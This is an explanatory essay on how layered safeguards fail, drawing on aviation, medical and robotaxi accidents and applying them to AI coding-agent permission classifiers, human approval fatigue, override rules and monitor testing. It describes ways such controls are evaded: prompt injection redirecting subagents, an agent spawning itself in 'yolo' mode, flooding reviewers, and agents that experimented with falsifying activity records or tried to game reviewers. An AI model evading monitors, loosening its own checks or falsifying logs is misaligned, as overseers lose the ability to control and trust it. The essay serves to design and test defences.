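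The sensor failure was a component fault, but the way MCAS interacted with the pilots made it much more dangerous. According to FAA (2020), a review by the US aviation regulator, MCAS reset itself whenever a pilot used the electric trim switch to bring the nose back up. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again, so the pilots' normal correction triggered the next command.

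Boeing had counted on the pilots as the fallback. In findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, Indonesian investigators concluded that a single sensor met the certification requirements partly because of incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond. The crews also lacked information, because an alert that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display.

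MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors does not show which one is wrong, so the safe response to a disagreement is to stop using the function. This is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function that has to keep working would need a third source of information, and no comparison helps if one cause makes all the sensors wrong in the same way.

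A designer can find similar weaknesses by tracing every automatic command back to its inputs and looking for commands that depend on only one. For example, a script might switch off idle cloud servers using the figures from a single load monitor. If the monitor breaks and reports zero, every server will look idle. The script should also check a second source, such as the record of customer requests, and do nothing if the two disagree.

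### Harmless steps add up to harm

MCAS had another common software flaw. Each command moved the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Several commands moved it so far that the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone. Boeing's revised software allows one activation for each steep-angle event and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control.

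The cloud agent's gateway could make the same mistake. Suppose a service has ten servers and needs six at its busiest, and a rule lets the agent remove one server per command. Every command obeys the rule, but the fifth leaves too few servers. The rule should require that at least six servers remain after each command, since the hazard is the state of having too few. Any check that limits only the size of each change may have this flaw.

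Judging joined commands as one action, as Claude Code's classifier does, helps when an agent submits the steps at once. It helps less when the steps are hours apart or come from different agents. For important limits, the cloud provider or the database should keep the running total, because it receives every change from every agent.

### Two authorities give opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Two protections should have kept them apart: an air traffic controller in Zurich and TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that both aircraft carried. When two TCAS units predict a collision, they coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

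The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended at almost the same rate, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands. The Boeing's crew told Zurich air traffic control about its descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

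The aircraft would probably have missed each other if just one of the two authorities had given orders. The rules did not settle which one the crews should obey, and the German investigators called the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual, for example, prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS order. It also told the crew to find the other aircraft before following the order, although TCAS relies on pilots reacting within five seconds. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguous international rules had led regulators and equipment makers to interpret them differently.

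Aviation authorities now tell pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. TCAS has priority because it exists for the occasions when a controller has already failed to keep aircraft apart, and because the controller cannot see what the TCAS units have agreed. Giving the controller priority would also have been consistent. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, noted that the design of TCAS allows no response to an order except following it.

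The sign of this mismatch is that two components can command the same thing and no document establishes which takes priority. A near miss can also reveal it. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people almost collided after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). US rules already gave TCAS priority, but the international rules still did not address the question when the Überlingen collision happened.

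### Two vetoes work against each other

Vetoes can conflict even though each only blocks actions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car with a separate, very sensitive emergency brake. The car's main system may calculate, correctly, that a manoeuvre is safe, but also that the manoeuvre will probably trigger the emergency brake. It then has to choose a worse one.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s behind a lorry at 10 m/s, and the main system plans to change lanes when the gap is 8 m. The emergency brake triggers when a collision is less than two seconds away. The car is gaining on the lorry by 5 m/s, so the brake triggers once the gap falls below 10 m. It would stop the car just before a safe lane change, perhaps with another vehicle close behind. To avoid this, the main system has to change lanes earlier or slow down.

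Two checkers can also leave the car with no permitted action at all. Suppose there is an obstacle 30 m ahead, and the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 3 m. To stop in time, it has to brake by at least

15² / (2 × 27) ≈ 4.2 m/s²

If a second checker prevents rear-end collisions by vetoing any braking above 3 m/s², then every possible command breaks one rule or the other. To rule this out, the designer has to show that

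A₁(x) ∩ A₂(x) ≠ ∅ for every state x that the system can reach

where A₁(x) and A₂(x) are the sets of actions that the two checkers allow in state x. The overlap should also contain the fallback's action. Where the designer cannot guarantee an overlap, one checker needs priority. Here it should be the one that prevents the frontal collision, because that collision is certain unless the car brakes and the other is only possible.

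The cloud agent could get stuck in the same way while moving a database. One rule forbids it from deleting the old copy until someone has tested the new one. Another, intended to save money, forbids it from running two copies for more than an hour. If the test takes two hours, the agent cannot comply with both. The logs would show one task denied under different rules in turn.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers have to develop the layers of a system together while keeping the differences that make the layers worth having. In the car, the main system may take into account what triggers the emergency brake, but the emergency brake should not rely on the main system's model of the road.

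### A reused part loses its old protection

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent electrical and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, reused some of the earlier software in the new machine but left out many of the interlocks and relied on software checks instead.

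In their investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner described how interlocks on the older Therac-20 had hidden a software fault. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 tended to blow when new students arrived and typed in settings in unusual ways. The software had one of the faults that later caused overdoses on the Therac-25, but the interlocks cut off the beam and nobody was hurt. Staff connected the blown fuses with the software only after the Therac-25 accidents.

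The Therac-20's good record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together. Suppose software makes 100 dangerous errors a year and an interlock stops 99.9% of them. The machine then has about one accident every ten years, compared with about two a week without the interlock, and an engineer who looks only at accidents might think the software rarely fails.

Before removing a protection, a designer should count how often it has acted. A coding agent might work in a sandbox for a year without causing harm, and its company might then decide to give it full network access. The year without harm is weak evidence for that decision, and the sandbox's log of blocked attempts is much better evidence, provided someone examines what each attempt would have done. If the log is long, the company should keep the sandbox or replace it with something equally strong. The makers of the Therac-25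 eventually added independent hardware to shut off the beam.

### Conditions change after the check

One of the Therac-25's faults depended on timing. After an operator typed in a treatment, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the beam type during those seconds, the screen showed the correction, but part of the machine kept the old setting.

Security engineers know a similar problem as "time of check to time of use". A checker approves an action based on the facts at one moment, but the action runs later. Suppose the cloud gateway confirms that a database has a backup, then waits overnight for a person to approve deleting the database. In the meantime, a routine clean-up removes the backup. When the person approves in the morning, the deletion destroys the only copy, even though the gateway, the clean-up program and the person all followed their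 instructions.

The risk grows with the delay. If a condition changes at random λ times a day on average, the chance that it changes within t days is

1 − e^(−λt)

A backup that disappears once every 30 days on average has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of disappearing within five seconds, the time an automated review might take, and about a 1 in 60 chance within twelve hours. Long waits for human approval therefore need more protection than quick automated checks.

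The checker for a car or robot allows for the delay by predicting the machine's next state. A software checker can't predict what other people will do to a shared server, but it can make its approval conditional. The version-control system Git has an option that overwrites a shared branch only if nobody has changed it since the programmer last fetched it. Similarly, the gateway could lock the backup until the deletion is complete, or check for the backup again immediately before deleting the database. Approvals that lack an expiry time or a record of the version the checker examined are signs of this problem.

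### A fallback acts on a wrong picture of events

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath. Engineers who analysed the crash for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had lost track of where she was.

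Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary taxi can obstruct other people. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco had reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. The fallback worked as intended, but it was designed for a different kind of accident.

Adding this accident to the tests would not solve the general problem. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. They expect the tests would include objects such as traffic cones, so the software would have to generalise from a cone to a person.

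A better approach is to choose the fallback that does the least harm under every explanation that still fits the evidence. After a side impact, the taxi blocks a lane if it stays where it is, but it may kill someone trapped underneath if it moves, so it should stay still unless it has good evidence that nobody is near the wheels. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after certain collisions.

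Automatic software rollbacks carry the same risk. When a health check fails after an update, the rollback restores the previous version. But if the update has already changed the database format, the old version may damage the new records. The rollback program should check the format first and, if it has changed, stop all writing to the database and call an engineer. Designers can look for such problems by giving each fallback a wrong diagnosis in a test environment and observing what it does.

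### A delegated instruction looks like a user's order

A coding agent often gives part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The main agent's instruction then appears in the subagent's session where a user's message would normally be. The classifier that checks the subagent's commands could therefore mistake the main agent's instruction for one from the user.

Suppose a user asks why a server is slow. The main agent decides a shared cache is to blame and tells a subagent to delete it. The user never mentioned deleting anything, but the subagent's session contains an explicit request for exactly this deletion, and in Claude Code an explicit request from the user clears most objections.

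Anthropic deals with this by running the classifier when a task is delegated, while the user's words are still available for comparison. The classifier can refuse the handoff. It runs again when the subagent finishes, because a prompt injection might have redirected the subagent mid-task. This second check covers everything the subagent did, but it can only add a warning to the subagent's report.

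The main agent may disregard the warning. Discarding the report would be stricter, but it would waste useful work after a false alarm and would not undo anything the subagent had already done. For work on important systems, a designer could withhold a flagged report until a person has read it.

The check at delegation is also a single point of failure, since a mistake there makes the subagent appear to have the user's authority. If every instruction were labelled with its origin, the classifier in the subagent's session could compare each command with the user's original request, and the subagent would never have more permission than the user gave. A designer can test for this problem by submitting the same dangerous request directly and through a subagent, then comparing the verdicts.

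### Approval of one action passes for consent to another

The meaning of an approval can also change within a single session. Anthropic describes two ways the classifier misjudges consent. In one, it accepts a broad request, such as cleaning up a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In the other, it treats the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

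Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. That is a reason to have ordinary code do part of the job. When a user approves an action through a button or a command, the program can store the exact action, its target and the number of times the agent may perform it. It can then compare the agent's later commands with this record without interpreting anything. Codex does a limited form of this by allowing a single retry after a user overrides a denial.

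Stored approvals do not cover permission that a user gives in conversation, which a model still has to interpret. Requiring a stored approval for every action would bring back the constant interruptions that these reviewers were built to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to require one only for irreversible actions. To estimate how common the problem is, a company can sample risky actions that the classifier allowed and have a person look for the words in which the user agreed to each one.

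### Causes and frequencies in accident reports

Accident reports are good evidence that a mismatch can cause harm, but much weaker evidence of how much each factor contributed. The Indonesian report on the first 737 MAX crash lists nine contributing factors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the report's definition of a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The factors are listed chronologically, and the investigators state that the order does not indicate how much each one mattered.

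Investigators also have to decide which cause to emphasise. The US investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk management as a contributing factor. A designer can accept their facts and still give more attention to the missing emergency brake, because a designer can change that.

Some disputes about causes make no difference to the design. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false sensor reading in the second 737 MAX crash to electrical faults, but NTSB (2023) maintained that an object, probably a bird, had broken off part of the sensor. Both agreed on the role of MCAS. Comparing two sensors would protect against either cause, as long as only one sensor was affected.

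Accident reports are a poor guide to frequency because they rarely count the times the same mismatch did no harm. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If every trip had carried the same risk, one fatal crash would be consistent with a rate between about 1 in 9,000 trips and 1 in 2 million. Even this range is unreliable, since the route was singled out only because of the crash. The figures also don't show how often the software had suppressed braking without consequences.

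For the same reason, a collection of famous accidents cannot show which mismatch is most common. To learn this about its own system, a company has to record near misses, such as blown fuses, conflicting orders and fallbacks that started for the wrong reason, along with how often each protection operated normally.

| Mismatch | Case | Sign that reveals it | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer disables or delays another | Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | A protection is off or slower in the riskiest operating mode | Keep both layers active and decide which has priority |
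| A powerful component relies on one reading | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | An automatic command has only one input | Compare independent sources and stop if they disagree |
| Harmless steps add up to harm | Repeated MCAS commands | A rule limits each change but not the total | Limit the resulting state |
| Two authorities give opposite orders | Überlingen, 2002 | No document establishes which order takes priority | Set one order of priority and train people to follow it |
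| Two vetoes work against each other | Self-driving car with a sensitive emergency brake | Different rules block the same task in turn | Show that a permitted action always exists, or give one veto priority |
| A reused part loses its old protection | Therac-25, 1985–1987 | The old protection acted often | Examine what it stopped, then keep or replace it |
| Conditions change after the check | Therac-25 settings corrected within eight seconds | Approvals have no expiry time or version | Check again at execution, or lock the conditions |
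| A fallback acts on a wrong picture of events | Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | The fallback causes harm when a test gives it a wrong diagnosis | Choose the action that is least harmful under every plausible explanation |
| A delegated instruction looks like a user's order | Claude Code subagents | A request gets a different verdict when it comes through a subagent | Check at delegation and label each instruction with its origin |
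| Approval of one action passes for consent to another | Misses by Claude Code's classifier | Nobody can find the words in which the user agreed | Store the exact action, target and number of uses |

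## Deciding what people approve and who may override a veto

A stored approval proves that a person agreed to an action, but not that they read the request. Many designs still rely on a person's approval as the last safeguard, so designers need to know how often people notice a dangerous request.

### A test of people against a classifier

Anthropic ran a large direct comparison before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

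The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could veto a command, 110 commands would still get through. The miss rate would be 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone, so a person answering every prompt would have added very little. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed.

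Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if it is fatigue, the larger problem is that testers approved about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh.

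The setting was artificial, which could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so a developer working on a real project might read more carefully. But a developer who has used the tool for months might read less carefully than someone being evaluated.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it built the classifier and used the result to justify a change to its product. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison covers only misses. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch. The same product missed 70% of unauthorised actions in Ji and colleagues' test with look-alike targets, where a person who knows which job is whose might do better. These doubts can't account for the whole gap in Anthropic's experiment, but the result applies to obvious dangers and inattentive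 reviewers.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, users had chosen their own mode, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

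### What users approve, refuse and stop reading

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. Users' settings files are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission for anything that starts with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same behaviour among 290 incident reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do.

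The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Users see a plan once per task, in ordinary language, and have an opinion about what it covers, whereas they see commands dozens of times a day and often can't interpret them without knowing the system. This suggests asking people about goals and scope, and leaving most individual commands to a sandbox and a checker. However, users may reject plans because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic's figures do not show whether they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

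Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), so warning people about the risk may not be enough. These are self-reports from volunteers, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

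Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on public projects. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure code quality, and better code would also deserve more approvals and fewer comments.

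### Which decisions to put before a person

A person helps most when they know something the checker doesn't, such as whether another team still needs a server. The decision should also matter enough to justify the interruption. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had similar preferences, with 65% wanting the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code and 57% wanting it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is consistent with its experiment if such reviews are rare and deliberate.

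Sending a decision to a person can also undo a correct judgement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It escalated all seven, but participants approved them 46% of the time.

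Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked 40% of the seven actions, compared with 60% in a group that decided on each action individually. The rule-writers set 81% of their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the prompts about overreach, so the rules settled little. Some approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may be glad of $12 insurance they hadn't requested. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

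What the prompt displays matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the file name and the recipient all look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers judged 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four prompt designs:

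| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

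Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts is uncertain because only 20 people used each design. Real reviewers would probably do worse with all four designs, because unsafe requests are rare in ordinary work and people have less reason to look for them.

For the cloud agent, a good prompt might state that the deletion will destroy two million customer records, that no restorable copy exists, and that a program read the database four minutes ago. The gateway should get these facts from the cloud provider, as it does for the checker, and not from the agent.

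A yes-or-no prompt doesn't suit every decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent: confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refusal of high-risk tasks. Supervision is the least dependable of these over long periods, as the Tempe safety driver's failure to keep watching the road showed.

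### Escalation as a queue

Each escalated request takes up a reviewer's time, so the number of requests a system can safely escalate has a limit. If λ requests arrive per hour, each takes s seconds to decide, and c reviewers are on duty, the share of their time that the requests take up is

u = λ × s / (3,600 × c)

If u is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as requests keep arriving at that rate. Waits become long well before that. For one reviewer, with requests arriving at random and decision times following the standard (exponential) assumption, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

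wait = s × u / (1 − u)

Suppose each agent takes 100 actions an hour and 7.2% of them need approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex. The table uses the average decision time of 33.2 seconds from Hossain and colleagues, though decisions in production work probably take longer.

| Agents per reviewer | Requests per hour | Reviewer's time used | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 33% | 16 seconds |
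| 10 | 72 | 66% | 66 seconds |
| 14 | 101 | 93% | About 7 minutes |
| 20 | 144 | 133% | The backlog grows by 36 requests an hour |

With 20 agents, 107 requests are waiting after three hours, and a new one will wait about an hour. The reviewer can keep up only by spending less time on each request. The short-description prompt would reduce the load to 65%, but in the experiment it more than doubled the share of unsafe requests approved. Putting a model reviewer first, as Codex does, would leave the human reviewer less than one request an hour.

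Such a queue can make a system less safe as it escalates more actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When every action was escalated, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were escalated. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one dangerous request among many harmless ones. The simulated results follow from the assumed fatigue, so they aren't evidence of how quickly real people tire. The performance of Anthropic's testers also declined, but from a much lower starting point.

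Managers can look for signs that reviewers have stopped reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, and whether complicated requests take no longer to review than simple ones. It also recommends moving people between tasks. A more direct check is Anthropic's method of occasionally showing reviewers a dangerous command that cannot run and counting how many refuse it.

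### The San Francisco power cut

The average number of requests for human help is a poor guide to the peak, because one event can make many systems ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and said after the power cut that it was adapting them to the size of its current fleet.

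Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some traffic signals were out from noon, that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. Some later accounts mistook these stops for more than 1,500 stalled cars.

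Waymo cars that stopped at junctions created a hazard. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The company's hotline for emergency services was overwhelmed, and a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the episode shows why the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard.

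In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each request took one minute, they could answer 4,200 an hour, or one per car every 43 minutes. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help within minutes. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their cars need help (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)), so outsiders cannot calculate how much spare capacity the staff have.

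Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a whole area as without power, so that cars there make fewer requests. A question that applies to the whole area is then answered once instead of hundreds of times. Marking an area also removes some human checks, and Waymo has not published how often those checks prevented a mistake.

A designer can prepare for such surges by estimating the load if every unit sends a request at the same time, ranking requests by urgency, and choosing what each unit does while it waits. A coding agent can usually leave the action undone and work on something else. A car should move out of traffic before waiting, if it can do so safely.

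### Rules for overriding a veto

Checkers sometimes block the right action, so somebody needs the power to overrule them. An override should specify who may give it, which exact action it covers, when it expires and what record remains. The person who gives it should have authority over whatever the action might damage, and that is not always the person who set the task. For the cloud agent, the rules might look like this:

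| Vetoed action | Who may override | What the override covers | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting branches after a vague request | The user who made the request | The named branches, once | At the end of the session |
| Switching off a server that another team may need | An engineer from that team | That server, once | After one hour |
| Opening a private folder to the internet | The data's owner and a security officer | That folder and no other | On a date they set |
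| Deleting a database that has no backup | Nobody | Nothing; the agent must make a backup first | Not applicable |

Codex's single-retry approval is a narrow form of these rules. The user picks an action from a list of up to ten recent denials and approves one retry. This limit keeps a hurried click from becoming a general permission. The reviewer also assesses the action again, which keeps a second check on the user's judgement.

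No user request can lift Claude Code's hard denials, and companies can add their own. But the user can still leave auto mode, so a hard denial restrains the agent more than the user. A company that wants the rule to bind employees too has to enforce it on the server or the network.

It also matters that machines check human overrides. Waymo says its remote staff give advice that the car can reject. Senator Markey's office reports that every company it questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office says a federal investigation of an accident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

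The record of an override should include the blocked action, the checker's reason, the person who overrode it, the time and the result. Without this record, a company cannot tell whether a rule blocks too much or a user overrides it too readily. The record should be kept where the agent cannot write to it, because some of OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying activity records. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

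### Who may change the checker's policy

A policy change needs more authority and more time than an override, because an override permits one action while a policy change affects every later one. Many tools blur the difference by offering a "don't ask again" button in the middle of a task. In June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either clicked it for shell commands or bypassed permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, and that a system should not treat them as a wish for standing permission. A safer design would record "don't ask again" clicks as suggestions for someone to consider after the task.

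The doer must not change the policy, because a checker can't effectively veto a doer that can loosen it. Even a doer that isn't malicious may try, because it is under pressure to finish its task. Claude Code's classifier blocks changes to the agent's own permission settings by default. Indirect ways around the checker must be blocked too. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in "yolo" mode, the common name for running an agent without approval prompts.

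In Codex, a company's managed policy takes precedence over an individual user's. This leaves the decision to whoever is responsible for any damage, and a team under deadline pressure cannot quietly weaken the policy. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse past reviews before changing the policy. That can help find rules that cause needless requests, but Codex is then advising on its own restrictions. A person should write or approve the change, then run the new policy on stored examples of dangerous actions to see which it would now allow.

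### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

For some systems, human oversight is a legal requirement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

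- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

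These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley), postponed them. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI embedded in products apply from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope).

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and most coding agents will fall outside the high-risk categories. Where it does apply, an approval button alone would be a weak way to meet the requirement for effective oversight, because people approve many dangerous requests. A provider would have a better case if it could show how often its reviewers catch dangerous requests, how long requests wait, and what the system does while they wait.

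## Testing the whole system and arguing that it is safe enough

A provider has to test its reviewers to show how often they catch dangerous requests, and the checkers, sandboxes and fallbacks around them need tests too. It makes sense to test single components first, because a failure is easier to trace when little else is running. Later tests have to cover the complete system, because some failures appear only when everything runs together.

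### From single components to the complete system

For the cloud agent, the tests could go in this order:

| Stage | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each component alone | Give the checker commands with known right answers, and run the rollback on a spare server | Miss rates, false-block rates, bugs and slow responses |
| 2. Pairs across a boundary | Crash the checker during a review, or veto a command and time the fallback | Actions that never reach the checker, missing verdicts that count as approval, and fallbacks that start too late |
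| 3. The assembled system | Give the agent whole tasks in a copy of the company's cloud, some of them with traps | Harm from a series of permitted steps, conflicting vetoes, and tasks the agent can no longer finish |
| 4. One layer removed | Repeat the tasks with the checker off, then with the gateway's fixed rules off | How much each layer contributes, and faults that another layer was hiding |
| 5. Monitoring in service | Record vetoes, overrides, outages and near misses | Situations that nobody thought to test, and changes over time |

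People who did not build the system should run these tests. The National Academies recommend that testers write their own requirements for test data and collect it separately. The Academies also suggest altering irrelevant details to check whether a model relies on a shortcut. For example, if the checker blocks the deletion of a database called "customers" but allows it after a tester renames the database "old-test", the checker is relying on the name.

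Testing a checker alone can make a system look safer than it is, because the test covers only the actions that reach the checker. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, 93 of the agent's 253 changes were file edits that Claude Code's classifier never reviewed. Counting those edits raised the miss rate from 70% to 81%.

If the complete system passes every test, its designers still don't know which layers prevented harm. They can find out by removing one layer at a time, which can also expose a fault like the one the Therac-20's interlocks concealed. They should do this only in a copy of the system where nothing can cause real harm.

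After launch, Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex asks for wider access, how often Auto-review refuses, how much delay it adds and how often users override it. They also check whether the agent tries to game the reviewer. These figures do not give a miss rate, because nobody knows which approved actions were dangerous. Random sampling helps little. If one approved action in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of containing one. A company can instead use a second, stricter monitor to choose which actions people examine. Anthropic's internal monitoring selects about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to review by hand, though it does not cover all its agents' activity.

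### What tests of agent checkers have found

OpenAI tested Auto-review by measuring its recall, the share of dangerous requests it denied (100% minus the miss rate). Dangerous requests were too rare in the company's own traffic for this test, so Trębacz and colleagues used existing test collections and synthetic cases.

| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
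| Prompt injections that try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All prompt injections, including those that try to delete or tamper with data | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard), a collection of attacks for testing monitors | 96.1% |

According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review allowed most of the missed injections because it judged them not serious enough to block, and their researchers often agreed. Some of the misses may therefore be labeling errors.

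The MonitoringBench figure is not comparable with the others, because an attack counts as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one of its actions. If every attack had three dangerous actions, a reviewer that independently caught each one 66% of the time would score 96%. But it might catch only a later action, after the first had already done the damage. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases in any of the four sets, so outsiders cannot calculate the margins of error.

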